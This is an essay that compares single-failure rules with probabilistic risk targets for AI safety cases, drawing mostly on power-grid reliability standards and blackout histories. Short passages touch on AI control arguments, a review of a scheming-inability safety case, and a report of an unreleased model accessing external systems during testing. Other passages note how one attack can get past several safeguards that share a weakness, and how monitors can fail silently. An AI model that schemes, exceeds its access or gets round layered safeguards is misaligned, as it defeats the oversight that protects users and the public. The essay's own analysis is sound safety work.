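# Single-Failure Rules and Probabilistic Risk Targets in AI Safety Cases

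## Two ways to decide that a system is safe enough

Before a company releases an AI model, it has to show that the model is safe enough, and someone has to decide what evidence is sufficient. Two kinds of test are available. A single-failure criterion requires the system to stay safe when any one of its protective measures stops working. A probabilistic risk target requires the estimated risk to be below a stated number. Engineers have used both on electric power grids for decades, applying the single-failure criterion to the network that carries power and the risk target to the power stations that supply it. There is therefore a long record of how each test performs on grids, but almost no such record for AI.

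### The safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It starts with a main claim, for instance that a chatbot open to the public poses no unacceptable risk of mass casualties. The developer breaks that claim into smaller ones and supports the smallest with evidence such as test results, expert reviews and reports from outsiders who tried to make the system misbehave. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) adds that the case must state its scope, meaning the model, the users and the protective measures for which the argument holds. The developer bears the burden of proof, since the system counts as unsafe until the argument is convincing. Typically the developer writes the case, a reviewer examines it, and a board or a regulator makes the decision.

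Energy, petrochemical and transport companies once showed safety mainly by following design rules. After accidents in the 1960s, 70s and 80s, critics objected that this gave companies little reason to examine the safety of the whole system, and safety cases emerged as the alternative. Buhl and colleagues favour them for AI partly because they let the developer choose the methods. They also report criticism that safety cases can give false assurance, because good ones are hard to write and check, and acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence on whether safety cases work.

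If the methods are left open, a safety case depends heavily on what "safe enough" means. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, write "acceptably safe" instead, which also needs a standard. In Buhl and colleagues' layout, that standard, or acceptance test, belongs in the part of the case called the objectives. Their illustrative objective allows at most a one in ten million chance per year that the system causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, use an illustrative limit of 0.1 percent on the chance of a catastrophe during the deployment period. If that period were a year, Buhl and colleagues' limit would be ten thousand times stricter for a disaster of roughly the same size.

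If a safety case sets no limit on how much risk the whole system may carry, nobody can work out how reliable any one part of it needs to be. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), a review of Google DeepMind's argument that a model lacks the ability to scheme against its overseers, warns that without a risk target the more detailed safety requirements "lack a quantitative anchor".

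OpenAI's policy has been vaguer than either sample. The April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* holds back a model whose capabilities reach a level labelled High until the associated risks are "sufficiently minimized", a phrase that specifies neither which failures the system must survive nor a numerical target. A group of OpenAI leaders recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees the result. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), the company was rewriting its safety rules by August 2026, after an unreleased model accessed external systems during an internal test. A month later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that matching the rigor of those for aviation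 or nuclear power would be hard. The UK government's AI Security Institute wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it wants to contribute to shared practice across the industry and is not seeking to mandate requirements, so for now the choice of test rests largely with developers.

One test may not be enough. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) argues that the thresholds used for AI, on computing power, capability or safety scores, are often incomplete or overlapping, so a safety case has to accommodate several criteria that may conflict. That is probably true of what developers face. But the decision to deploy is still yes or no, so someone needs to know which criterion prevails when two disagree.

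### Safeguards, and how they fail together

A safeguard is any measure meant to prevent or limit harm from an AI system. Some safety cases don't need safeguards. Clymer and colleagues distinguish an inability argument, in which the model could not cause a catastrophe even without safeguards, from a control argument, in which it might be able to but safeguards prevent it. They expected developers to start with inability arguments and turn to control arguments as models grew more powerful. A single-failure criterion can be applied to a control argument because the argument relies on safeguards that can be removed one at a time.

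*Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, an August 2026 survey from the AI governance research centre GovAI, sorts current safeguards into five kinds. Developers filter dangerous material out of the training data, train the model further (for example, to refuse harmful requests), monitor how people use it, control who gets access, and evaluate it before release. An evaluation doesn't block misuse by itself, but it informs the choice of the other four safeguards, so a mistaken evaluation can leave all of them too weak.

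Developers rarely rely on one safeguard. Defence in depth means using several, so that harm occurs only if more than one fails. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, applies the idea to model alignment, sandboxing (running the model in an isolated environment), safeguards that block harmful activity, and monitoring. In an earlier statement, *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI says it stacks interventions "to create safety through redundancy". *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) gives a more demanding definition from safety engineering, in which the layers must be independent of one another and different in kind.

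Independence matters because of common-cause failure, in which several components or safeguards fail together for one shared reason. Two power lines on the same towers will both go down if a tower collapses. Similarly, if an AI system's refusal training and its classifier (a second model that screens requests or answers) both used the same collection of known attacks, one new attack could get past both.

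Redundancy can also disappear without anyone noticing. A latent failure is a fault that stays hidden until someone needs the component. A circuit breaker, the switch that disconnects faulty grid equipment, can look healthy for years and then stick when it has to open. Similarly, a monitoring system that has stopped receiving data from one product looks the same as one with nothing to report, so the developer believes it has two working layers when it has only one.

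### The two tests

A deterministic test starts from a fixed list of failures. For each one, the analyst uses experiments or engineering principles to work out the state the system would end up in, then compares that state with fixed limits. The system passes only if every state lies within the limits. Analysts do not weight the results by probability. Instead, as Touzet and colleagues explain, they assume unfavourable conditions from the start, such as a slow response by the operator, reasoning that a system that survives those will cope with milder ones. The single-failure criterion is the version of this test that lists the failure of each component on its own and requires that none of these failures lead to the unacceptable outcome.

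A probabilistic test starts from scenarios, as many as the analyst can find. Each scenario *i* gets a likelihood *p* and a harm *h*, and the risk is the sum over all of them:

R = p₁h₁ + p₂h₂ + … + pₙhₙ

The system passes if R lies below a limit set in advance. Some targets fix the size of the harm and limit only its probability, as both of the sample limits above do. Here the analyst tries to avoid both pessimism and optimism, because the total is meant to estimate the actual risk. The calculation cannot supply the limit, so a regulator, a company or the public has to judge how much risk is tolerable.

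A system can pass either test and fail the other. For example, suppose an AI model faces one serious attack a year, a successful attack does $100 million of damage, and the limit on expected damage is $100,000 a year.

Model A has two safeguards, either of which can stop the attack alone, so it passes the single-failure criterion. Each safeguard has a 2 percent chance of failing against the attack. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.04 percent, and the expected damage is $40,000 a year, so Model A also meets the risk target. If half of each safeguard's failures come from a weakness that the two share, the chance that both fail rises to about 1 percent. Model A still passes the single-failure criterion, even though its expected damage is now about $1 million a year, ten times the limit.

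Model B has only one safeguard, which fails against one attack in 10,000. Without it, the attack would succeed, so model B fails the single-failure criterion. Its expected damage is $10,000 a year, a tenth of the limit.

| | Single-failure criterion | Expected damage per year | Risk target ($100,000) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A, independent failures | Pass | $40,000 | Pass |
| Model A, shared weakness | Pass | about $1 million | Fail |
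| Model B | Fail | $10,000 | Pass |

The risk target looks like the better test here only because the example gives the true probabilities, whereas a real analyst has only estimates. If model B's safeguard actually fails against one attack in 100, the model's expected damage is $1 million a year, and the risk calculation would not reveal that the estimate was wrong. The single-failure criterion rejects model B regardless of the safeguard's failure rate.

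The same disagreement occurs on real grids. *Data Development and Composite Probabilistic Adequacy Evaluation* (McCalley and Goossen, 2025) has a chart for one power system that shows contours of equal risk and the boundary between operating conditions that pass the deterministic test and those that fail it. The boundary crosses several contours instead of following one, so some conditions that pass carry more risk than others that fail.

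### Why power grids are the comparison

A power grid consists of generators, high-voltage lines, transformers that step the voltage up or down, and customers. Generation has to match demand at every moment. Each line and transformer can carry only so much power, and an overloaded line heats up and sags. Operators can tell generators how much to produce, but they have much less control over the route the power takes. Power divides among all the available paths according to the electrical properties of the lines, so when one line goes out of service, its share moves to the others almost at once.

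When a power line fails, the remaining lines pick up its load, so an overload can spread. For example, three identical lines, each with a limit of 100 megawatts, might together carry 240 megawatts to a city, or 80 each. If one line fails, the other two carry 120 each. If the overload lasts, one of them will sag into a tree, or the protection system (the relays and breakers that disconnect faulty equipment) will switch it off. The last line then carries all 240 megawatts and fails too. Engineers call this a cascading outage. If the operator had kept the total to 200 megawatts, losing the first line would have left the other two exactly at their limits, and the city would have kept its power.

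The N-1 rule requires a power system with N components to remain secure when any one of them is missing, leaving N-1 (Chatzivasileiadis, 2018, *Optimization in Modern Power Systems*). The sudden loss of a component is called a contingency, and planners work through standard lists of contingencies, some of which involve more than one loss.

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the continent's grids, divides reliability into security and adequacy. Security is the ability to withstand a sudden disturbance. McCalley and Goossen describe how planners and operators judge it pass or fail against the list of contingencies. Adequacy is the ability to meet total demand at all times, allowing for reasonably expected outages. Planners judge it probabilistically, usually by a guideline that supply should fall short on fewer than 0.1 days a year.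 The industry has therefore used both kinds of test on the same physical system for long enough to learn where each goes wrong. Touzet and colleagues see a similar mixture in other safety-critical industries and propose it for AI.

The comparison between power grids and AI has limits. AI safeguards are harder to count than lines, transformers and generators, because it is often unclear where one safeguard ends and the next begins, especially when several come from training the same model. Grid components mostly fail by accident, through weather, wear or human error, but people search for ways to defeat AI safeguards. Clymer and colleagues would base a control argument on the assumption that some of the models do this too. Grid engineers also have failure statistics, such as the NERC outage databases that McCalley and Goossen use to estimate how often a given kind of line or generator fails.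 For AI, Touzet and colleagues name the lack of historical data as one reason why the risk is so uncertain.

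## How the N-1 test works and how it became law

North American planners must run the N-1 test on their part of the high-voltage network every year. The rules are in NERC's standard TPL-001-5, *Transmission System Planning Performance Requirements* (numbered TPL-001-5.1 since a correction in 2020).

### Running the test

The planner first chooses a starting state for a computer model of the grid. The model includes existing and planned equipment, demand forecasts, and firm commitments to carry power for others. Several starting states are needed because a grid that is secure on a mild night may not be secure in a heat wave. TPL-001-5 requires studies of peak demand in one of the next two years and in year five, and of a period of low demand. The planner then varies the assumptions, for instance by retiring a power station early, to see how much they affect the results.

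Planners next list the contingencies. A large grid has thousands of components, so they may limit the list to the events they expect to be most severe, as long as they can explain the selection to an auditor. They also have to coordinate with neighbouring planners, because a failure on one company's grid can overload another's.

The planner then simulates each loss in turn. The simulation removes the failed component and everything the protection system would disconnect, and assumes the operator does not intervene. It also includes knock-on effects, so the results show the first steps of a cascading outage. For example, a generator may shut down because the voltage has dropped too low, or a second line may trip because the extra load exceeds its relay's limit.

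After each loss, the planner checks three things. Flows must stay within the rating of every line and transformer, voltages must stay within limits the planner set in advance, and the grid must remain stable in the first seconds after the fault. Generators on a connected grid all turn in step, and a short circuit can push some of them ahead of the others. To pass the stability check, no generator may fall out of step, and the swings in power must die away.

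If any check fails, the planner has to write a plan that lists each deficiency and its remedy. The remedy could be a new line, a faster relay, an automatic scheme that shuts down a generator, or an operating procedure that limits flows. No plan is required if a check fails in only one of the varied cases.

Operators in control rooms apply the same test to the grid's current state. McCalley and Goossen note that computing time matters far more there, because operators must act on the result before demand and generation change again.

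### Three lines to a city

Suppose three equal lines, each with a capacity of 500 MW, connect a power source to a city. Together they can carry 1,500 MW, but the N-1 rule limits their total load to 1,000 MW, the most that any two could carry if the third failed. At that limit, each line carries about 333 MW, two-thirds of its capacity.

For *n* equal lines of capacity *C*, the limit is:

N-1 limit = (n − 1) × C

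The rule leaves half of the capacity idle with two lines, but only a tenth with ten. On real grids, planners need a simulation to find the limit because power rarely divides equally among the lines. If one of the two surviving lines took 60 percent of the flow, it would reach 500 MW when the total was only 833 MW, which would be the limit for that contingency.

Limiting the flow to 1,000 MW in advance is preventive action. If the city needs more power, the operator has power stations on the city's side of the lines generate the rest. The operator pays for this every hour, although a line fails in very few of those hours.

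Corrective action, taken after a line is lost, is possible because lines take time to heat up and can briefly carry more than their normal limit. Suppose each line can carry 600 MW for 15 minutes. The operator could then allow a total of 1,200 MW, because the loss of one line would put 600 MW on each of the others. The operator would have 15 minutes to raise local generation by 200 MW, which would bring the total on the lines down to 1,000 MW. TPL-001-5 allows such adjustments only if the operator can complete them while the short-term ratings still apply. Corrective action lets the same lines carry more power, but it makes the city's supply depend on local generators responding when called.

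Suppose a storm takes out one line while 1,000 MW is flowing. The city keeps its power, with 500 MW on each remaining line. But the grid no longer meets the N-1 rule, since another failure would put all 1,000 MW on the last line. With two lines in service, the N-1 limit is 500 MW, and the operator has to reduce the flow to that level before anything else fails. The N-1-1 test checks whether the grid can survive one loss, a readjustment and then another loss. It is milder than an N-2 test, in which both components fail before anyone can react.

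N-1-1 matters most for maintenance, when the first outage is certain. Crews have to take every line out of service at some point, so the grid is often missing a line, but a test that always starts from a complete grid ignores this. The previous version of the standard required planners to model planned outages only if they lasted at least six months. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees grid reliability in the United States, objected in 2013 that planners could leave out shorter outages of important equipment.

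TPL-001-5 dropped the six-month threshold. Planners now choose which outages to study by a documented method, may not exclude one only because it is short, and test the loss of another component during each outage they study. They must run similar studies for equipment, such as large transformers, that could take a year or more to replace and may have no spare. MISO, a grid operator in the central United States, warned that companies would read "known" outages to mean scheduled ones, and that they schedule very few outages years ahead. FERC answered in *Transmission Planning Reliability Standard TPL-001-5* (2020) that maintenance is certain to happen eventually and therefore counts as known. But it did not change the wording, so MISO's concern may still have some force.

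### From voluntary criteria to law

On November 9, 1965, a relay at a hydroelectric station near Niagara Falls disconnected one of five lines that carried power north into Ontario. Engineers had set the relay to act at a load well below what the line could safely carry. The power moved to the other four lines, which tripped within seconds, so with these relay settings the five lines would have failed an N-1 test. The disturbance spread through Ontario and the northeastern United States, and about 30 million people lost power.

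Utilities founded NERC in 1968 in response. For almost four decades, its planning criteria were voluntary, and it could not fine companies that ignored them. Congress changed this after the August 2003 blackout. According to a later FERC filing, the Energy Policy Act of 2005 provided for a reliability organization, certified by FERC, that would develop mandatory and enforceable standards.

NERC became that organization in 2006. According to FERC's *Interpretation of Transmission Planning Reliability Standard* (2011), NERC submitted 107 standards, and in March 2007 FERC approved 83 of them in Order 693, including four on transmission planning. FERC also directed NERC to modify 56 of the 83. The standards became enforceable that June, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day.

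Industry experts draft a standard, stakeholders vote on it, NERC's board adopts it, and FERC approves it or sends it back. FERC can order NERC to deal with a problem, but it must give due weight to NERC's technical expertise. The law therefore gives the companies that must obey a standard an unusually large part in writing it.

The wording mattered much more once fines were possible. One argument concerned a footnote about planners who meet the test for a single loss by arranging to cut off some customers. In Order 693, FERC told NERC to clarify the footnote, and it rejected a revised version in 2012. The version it approved in 2013 allows a narrow exception to the basic N-1 requirement. It limits such cuts to 75 MW for US companies and requires a process open to the people affected.

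European operators also applied the N-1 rule for many years before the EU wrote it into law. Kjølle, Jakobsen and colleagues surveyed nine of them in *State of the art on reliability assessment in power systems* (2014). Most reported applying the rule strictly, but most also said they sometimes accepted worse consequences when a failure seemed improbable. If both answers are accurate, strict application still left some room for judgment.

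The European Commission made the N-1 rule EU law in its 2017 guideline on electricity transmission system operation, which is binding despite its name. After a contingency, the elements that remain in service in an operator's area must be able to cope with the new situation without breaching operational security limits. The "1" in N-1 stands for one event on the operator's contingency list, and that event can involve several components if they share a cause. The guideline suspends the requirement while an operator prepares and activates its corrective measures, and in most cases also where the consequences would stay local. It also began a move toward probabilistic assessment.

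### A graded rule

TPL-001-5 covers much more than the loss of one component. It sorts events into eight categories, P0 to P7, and adds a list of extreme events. In P0 to P7, the grid must remain stable, avoid cascading outages and stay within its equipment ratings. The categories differ mainly in whether the planner may deliberately cut off customers to meet those conditions. Losing customers whose only supply ran through the failed equipment does not count as deliberately cutting them off.

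Some of the events involve a busbar, the conductor in a substation where several lines meet, or a bus-tie breaker, which connects two busbars. A shunt device helps control voltage.

| Category | What fails | May the planner cut off other customers? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| P0 | Nothing | No |
| P1 | One generator, line, transformer, shunt device or pole of a direct-current line | No, apart from the 75 MW exception |
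| P2 | A line opens without a fault | No, apart from the 75 MW exception |
| P2 | A busbar or breaker develops a fault | Only at 300 kV or below, or if it is a bus-tie breaker |
| P3 | A generator, then (after readjustment) another component | No, apart from the 75 MW exception |
| P4 | A component develops a fault and a breaker sticks | Only at 300 kV or below, or if it is a bus-tie breaker |
| P5 | A component develops a fault and an unduplicated part of its protection system fails | Only at 300 kV or below |
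| P6 | A line, transformer, shunt device or direct-current pole, then (after readjustment) another of these | Yes |
| P7 | Two neighbouring circuits on the same towers, or both poles of a direct-current line | Yes |
| Extreme events | For example, two losses with no time to readjust, a whole substation, a major gas pipeline, or a cyberattack | No performance requirement |

The planner must study the effects of an extreme event. If the event would cause a cascading outage, the planner must also evaluate ways to make it less likely or less harmful, but does not have to adopt any of them.

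N-1-1 appears twice in the table. The planner may rely on cutting off customers if the first loss is a line or a transformer (P6), but not if it is a generator (P3). Category P7 lists a common-cause failure as a single event, so nobody needs to estimate how often a tower collapses. The standard excludes cases where two circuits share towers for a mile or less.

In general, TPL-001-5 requires the grid to perform better in more likely events. McCalley and Goossen therefore call it risk-based in philosophy but deterministic in implementation. A committee considers probability once, when it assigns types of event to categories for a whole continent. After that, every planner gets only a pass or a fail. Losing a line is a P1 event whether lightning strikes that line every summer or it has not failed in thirty years.

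### When the protection system fails

The P1 test assumes that the protection system works. A short circuit occurs, relays detect it, breakers open, and the grid loses one line. If a relay fails instead, the short circuit continues until backup protection clears it. Backup protection is delayed to give the primary system time to act, and it often disconnects more equipment. One fault and one broken relay can therefore disconnect several lines.

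A relay failure is the closest thing on a grid to the failure of an AI safeguard. A relay exists to stop harm from spreading, not to carry power to customers, and its failure can go unnoticed. A planner who removes lines one at a time but assumes that every relay works is like a developer who tests a model against many attacks but assumes that the classifier is running.

NERC warned the industry about the problem in March 2009, after three significant disturbances in five years, each caused by the failure of a single protection component. Le and Kidney's *TPL-001-5.1 P5 Contingencies and Auditor Expectations* lists them as Westwing in 2004, Broad River in 2007 and PacifiCorp East in 2008. At Westwing, a substation near Phoenix, a relay failed to clear a short circuit for more than half a minute, and all three reactors at the Palo Verde nuclear plant shut down. Experts from FERC, NERC and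 the industry discussed the Westwing case at length at NERC's *Technical Conference* (2011).

By then the issue had become a legal dispute. PacifiCorp had asked NERC whether planners who test a single loss must also consider that protection might fail. The standard was unclear because it required them to include the effects of protection systems, "including any backup or redundant systems". NERC partly blamed the switch to mandatory standards, which had split one voluntary document into four and left some requirements where they hardly applied. It told PacifiCorp that planners did not have to consider protection failures in these tests, because other standards, on multiple losses, covered them. In March 2010 FERC instead proposed reading the standard to require planners to study the failure of any primary protection system that had no duplicate.

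Twenty-seven organizations commented, almost all in support of NERC. Trade associations and others estimated that FERC's reading would cost $24 billion and take 10 to 20 years of construction. They assumed that companies would have to duplicate every primary protection system. FERC replied in Order 754, in September 2011, that it had never meant to require this and only wanted planners to study the failures. But it accepted NERC's interpretation and passed the underlying question to technical experts.

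NERC then spent two years collecting data on protection systems at nearly 4,000 busbars. Its committees concluded in 2015 that the risk was "not an endemic problem" but was large enough to justify changing the standard. According to the *Petition of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation for Approval* (2018), the fifth draft passed with 66.69 percent of the vote, just over the two-thirds it needed.

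The new version broadened category P5, which had covered only certain relays, to four kinds of component: relays, the communication links between them, the direct-current supply that powers a substation's protection, and the control circuits that open the breakers. If one of these has no duplicate, the planner has to simulate a fault during which it fails. If the simulated grid falls short of P5's performance requirements, the planner needs a plan to correct the problem. The plan may add a duplicate, but NERC stresses that other remedies are acceptable.

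A communication link or power supply is exempt if a control centre monitors it and receives its alarms. NERC reasoned that staff would find and repair a monitored component quickly, making it about as safe as a duplicated one. The exemption is a sensible answer to latent failures and probably much cheaper than duplication, but it works only for defects that the monitor can detect. Most parts of a control circuit are unmonitored and can stay broken until the next periodic test, so the exemption covers only one part in that circuit, the coil that opens the breaker.

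FERC and NERC still disagreed about the worst case. High-voltage lines carry power on three conductors, called phases. P5 covers a short circuit from one phase to the ground, which is fairly common. A short circuit across all three phases is rarer and more severe. NERC classed a three-phase short circuit combined with a protection failure as an extreme event, to be studied but not necessarily fixed. In 2019 FERC proposed to require a plan wherever this combination could lead to a cascading outage.

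NERC answered that its records showed more than 12,000 occasions since 2011 on which protection had not worked properly. Of these, 28 involved three-phase faults, and a breaker failed to open in only ten of those. None of the ten led to an event serious enough to report under NERC's rules. FERC found this persuasive and dropped the proposal in January 2020.

The figures show that the combination is rare, at fewer than two cases a year, but they are much weaker evidence of how bad it would be. Even if one in four such failures led to a serious event, ten in a row would pass without one about 6 percent of the time. FERC had in effect used an argument about probability, based on a small sample, to decide what a deterministic rule should cover.

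The revised standard took effect in July 2023, more than 14 years after NERC's warning. The plans to fix P5 failures follow a separate, later timetable (Ianni, 2024, *TPL-001-5.1 Implementation Plan*). Some of the remedies are cheap. PJM (2025), which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states and Washington, D.C., recommended about $2.4 million of substation upgrades to address P5 failures. These upgrades were one round of projects by one operator, so their cost can't be compared directly with the $24 billion estimate, but it suggests how much that estimate depended on duplicating everything.

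NERC keeps extending its planning standards in the same way. FERC (2025) approved a separate standard for extreme heat and cold. The next version of the main standard, TPL-001-6, concerns solar farms, batteries and other sources that connect to the grid through power electronics. The New York State Reliability Council's *NERC Reliability Standard Balloting Summary* (2026) lists the vote on it for late April and early May 2026. NERC's *Project 2025-04 Order No. 901 Planning Studies* gives November 4, 2026 as the deadline for filing a new or revised standard with FERC.

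### Why regulators liked the rule

A regulator can explain the N-1 rule in a sentence, and a company can tell in advance whether it will pass. The two do not have to agree on how likely a failure is, which is an advantage when failures are rare and the company that estimates the likelihood also pays for the remedy.

The rule is also easy to audit. Companies keep their evidence for three years, and NERC and its regional bodies can check it through audits, spot checks and investigations. Under the penalty scheme in TPL-001-5, an auditor can grade some violations from documents by checking which required studies are missing. In the part of the test that covers flows and voltages, a planner who omits the studies for one category from P2 to P7 commits a moderate violation. Omitting two categories is a high violation, and omitting three or more, or failing to study P0 or P1, is a severe one.

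The auditor mostly establishes, though, that the planner did the studies and wrote the plans. A grid can fail the simulation without a violation as long as the planner has an adequate plan to fix the problem. A complete set of studies also does not make the grid secure if the model is wrong.

Uniformity matters because an outage in one grid can reach connected grids within seconds, so a company that spends money on reserve capacity gains little if its neighbour does not. A common rule lets each company rely on the others and stops any of them from saving money at the others' expense. But NERC standardises only the procedure and the categories. Each planner sets its own voltage limits, decides how quickly power swings must die away, and defines the criteria for identifying instability, so two companies can run the same test on similar grids and get different results.

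## What the N-1 test misses

A grid that passes the N-1 test can survive any single loss on the planner's list if everything else behaves as it does in the computer model. In North America in 2003, Great Britain in 2019, and Spain and Portugal in 2025, ordinary faults grew into blackouts because something else did not behave as modeled.

### Failures with a shared cause

Suppose a line has two relays, either of which can disconnect it after a short circuit, and each relay fails 1 time in 100. The pair passes the single-failure criterion because either relay can still disconnect the line if the other is removed, and it would pass even if the two relays always failed together.

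Nuclear engineers developed a simple way to measure the difference in the 1970s, called the beta-factor model. Let Q be the chance that a relay fails when the grid needs it, and β the share of those failures with a cause that disables both relays, such as a wrong setting that an engineer copied from one to the other. The shared cause then occurs with probability βQ, and each relay fails for reasons of its own with probability (1 − β)Q. Both relays are out of action if the shared cause occurs or if each happens to fail separately:

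P(both fail) ≈ βQ + [(1 − β)Q]²

The formula ignores the very small chance that a shared failure and two separate failures happen at once. If the relays are independent, β is zero and the probability that both fail is 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. If a tenth of failures are shared, the first term is 0.001 and the second is 0.009 × 0.009, or 0.000081, for a total of about 11 in 10,000.

| Share of failures with a common cause (β) | Both relays fail, times in 10,000 | Single-failure criterion |
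| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | Pass |
| 5% | 6 | Pass |
| 10% | 11 | Pass |
| 50% | 50 | Pass |
| 100% | 100 | Pass |

At a β of 10 percent, the shared cause accounts for more than nine-tenths of the double failures. A third relay of the same kind would therefore cut the chance that all the relays fail only from 10.8 to 10 in 10,000. Halving β, perhaps by buying the second relay from a different manufacturer, would cut it to about 6. The same formula produced the 1 percent chance of a double failure for the AI model whose two safeguards shared a weakness.

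Planners can deal with a shared cause by listing it as a single event, as TPL-001-5 does for circuits on the same towers. But they have to think of the cause first, and it may affect equipment that looks unrelated, as when extreme cold disabled Texas power stations and their gas supply in 2021.

Lightning was the shared cause of several generator losses in Great Britain on August 9, 2019. It struck a high-voltage line north of London just before 5 p.m. The protection system correctly cleared the fault in about a tenth of a second, and the line was soon back in service. But the Hornsea offshore wind farm cut its output by 737 MW because its control software reacted unstably to the change in voltage. At the Little Barford gas power station, a steam turbine producing 244 MW shut down after its speed sensors gave conflicting readings. Small generators on local networks, with a combined output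 of about 500 MW, switched off because their protection systems wrongly registered the disturbance as a lost connection to the main grid.

The operator was holding about 1,000 MW of fast reserve, enough for the largest single loss it expected, so by its own calculations the grid was N-1 secure. The grid lost nearly 1,500 MW, and the frequency, normally 50 hertz, fell to 49.1 before the reserve halted the drop. About a minute later, steam pressure that had built up at Little Barford shut down one of its gas turbines, removing another 210 MW. The frequency fell again, and at 48.8 hertz automatic relays disconnected about 1.1 million customers to save the rest of the grid. They all had power again within 45 minutes.

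The assumption that a routine lightning strike would not take out two large generators was wrong. If Hornsea and the steam turbine had each tripped five times a year, independently, they would have tripped within a second of each other about once in 600,000 years. That figure does not apply to a strike that disturbed both. Britain has since changed how it decides which losses its reserve must cover.

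### Faults that wait for an emergency

The British generators had weaknesses that caused no trouble until the voltage dipped. Relay engineers call such latent failures in protection systems "hidden failures", and ordinary maintenance can leave them in place for years. Suppose hidden faults develop in a relay at a rate of λ per year, and crews discover them only at tests T years apart. A fault then goes unnoticed for half the interval on average, so the relay is out of order for this fraction of the time:

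Unavailability ≈ λT / 2

With one fault per hundred relay-years and a test every six years, the relay is broken 3 percent of the time. If a monitor raised an alarm at once and a crew repaired the relay within a week, that would fall to about 0.02 percent.

A hidden failure is especially dangerous because another fault can trigger it. A relay with the wrong setting may cause no trouble until a short circuit on a neighbouring line changes the currents and voltages around it. The relay then disconnects a healthy line, so the grid loses a second line seconds after the first, before an operator can readjust anything.

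Duplicating a relay protects against only one kind of error. Suppose a relay misses 1 in 100 short circuits and trips wrongly in 1 in 100 nearby disturbances. With two independent relays, either of which can open the breaker, missed short circuits fall from 100 in 10,000 to 1, but wrong trips almost double, from 100 in 10,000 to 199. Engineers can require two out of three relays to agree, which reduces both kinds of error, but this costs more and the relays can still fail together from a shared cause.

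Arun Phadke and James Thorp, two engineers who studied hidden failures in the 1990s, pointed to NERC's records of major disturbances from 1984 to 1988. Relays played some part in about three-quarters of these disturbances. That share is an upper bound on the role of latent failures, because it includes cases in which relays worked as designed but still helped the disturbance spread. Even so, it casts doubt on a test that mostly assumes protection will work.

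### Operators who do not know what has failed

Operators can restore N-1 security after a first loss only if they know about the loss.

At 2:14 p.m. on August 14, 2003, the alarm software at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, stopped working, and the operators did not realise it. MISO, which was supposed to monitor the wider region, had a program for testing contingencies, but bad data and a staff mistake kept it from working properly for most of the afternoon.

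At 3:05 p.m., a 345-kilovolt line near Cleveland sagged into a tree and tripped while carrying only 44 percent of its rated load. The US-Canadian task force that investigated the blackout modelled the grid as it was just before the line tripped and found that it could have withstood any one of more than 800 contingencies, including the loss of this line. The grid was therefore N-1 secure, and it survived the loss. Afterwards, though, it could no longer survive every possible further loss. NERC's rules gave FirstEnergy 30 minutes to correct that, but its operators did nothing because they had received no alarm.

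A second line, loaded to 88 percent of its rating, hit a tree at 3:32 p.m., and a third, loaded to 93 percent, hit one at 3:41 p.m. Their load moved to smaller lines, which began to fail. At 4:05 p.m., a relay disconnected another major line that had no short circuit, because the relay could not distinguish the heavy current and low voltage from a distant fault. As in 1965, a relay had removed a line that the grid badly needed. The collapse spread across the northeastern United States and Ontario within minutes, and about 50 million people lost power.

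According to the National Academies' *Enhancing the Resilience of the Nation's Electricity System* (2017), this simple fault grew into the largest blackout in US history because two computer errors left operators unaware of the state of the grid. The task force thought that disconnecting about 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron before 4:05 p.m. might have prevented the wider collapse, but operators who believed the grid was healthy had no reason to do so.

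Planners also assume that a line is sound as long as its load stays within its rating, but the rating is valid only if nothing has grown into the space below the line. That assumption was already wrong before the software failed, because FirstEnergy had not kept the trees short enough. The three lines were separate entries on a contingency list, but their failures had the same cause, the company's neglected maintenance.

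### Cascades that are not on the list

A grid with 1,000 components has 1,000 possible single losses, 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three. Nobody can study them all in detail, but researchers can sample many with simplified models. SMC España's *La transición hacia las energías limpias en Europa podría aumentar el riesgo* (2026) describes a study in *Joule* that examined billions of possible triggering events on Europe's grid. The researchers found that the grid could become more prone to blackouts as emissions fall to zero. Spending another €1.1 billion to €2.5 billion a year on stability and transmission, about 2 percent of current power system spending, could reduce that risk.

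A longer list of failures is not enough if the simulation leaves out how a failure spreads. The blackout in Spain and Portugal on April 28, 2025, the first in Europe caused by excessive voltage, is an example.

Voltage depends on reactive power, the part of the power in an alternating-current grid that flows back and forth without delivering energy. Supplying reactive power raises the voltage nearby, and absorbing it lowers the voltage. Long lines supply more than they absorb when they carry little load, so the voltage tends to rise when flows fall.

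Shortly after noon, power and voltage on the Spanish grid began to oscillate. The operator, Red Eléctrica, reduced exports to France and Portugal and put more lines into service. These measures stopped the oscillations but raised the voltage. The company had also switched off some shunt reactors, which absorb reactive power, because the oscillations had temporarily lowered the voltage. According to Red Eléctrica's *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025), the company then requested another gas power station in the south to help control voltage. The station needed an hour and a half to start, but the grid collapsed about ten minutes after the request.

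At 12:32:57 on 28 April 2025, a transformer in the province of Granada tripped. It had been delivering 355 MW from power plants that also absorbed reactive power, so losing them raised the voltage. *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, describes what followed. Plants producing 727 MW disconnected in Badajoz 19 seconds later, and plants producing another 928 MW disconnected in five provinces about a second after that. Each disconnection removed more reactive power absorption and raised the voltage at the remaining plants. Automatic relays disconnected customers, as in Britain in 2019, but this raised the voltage further. By 12:33:24 the Spanish grid had collapsed.

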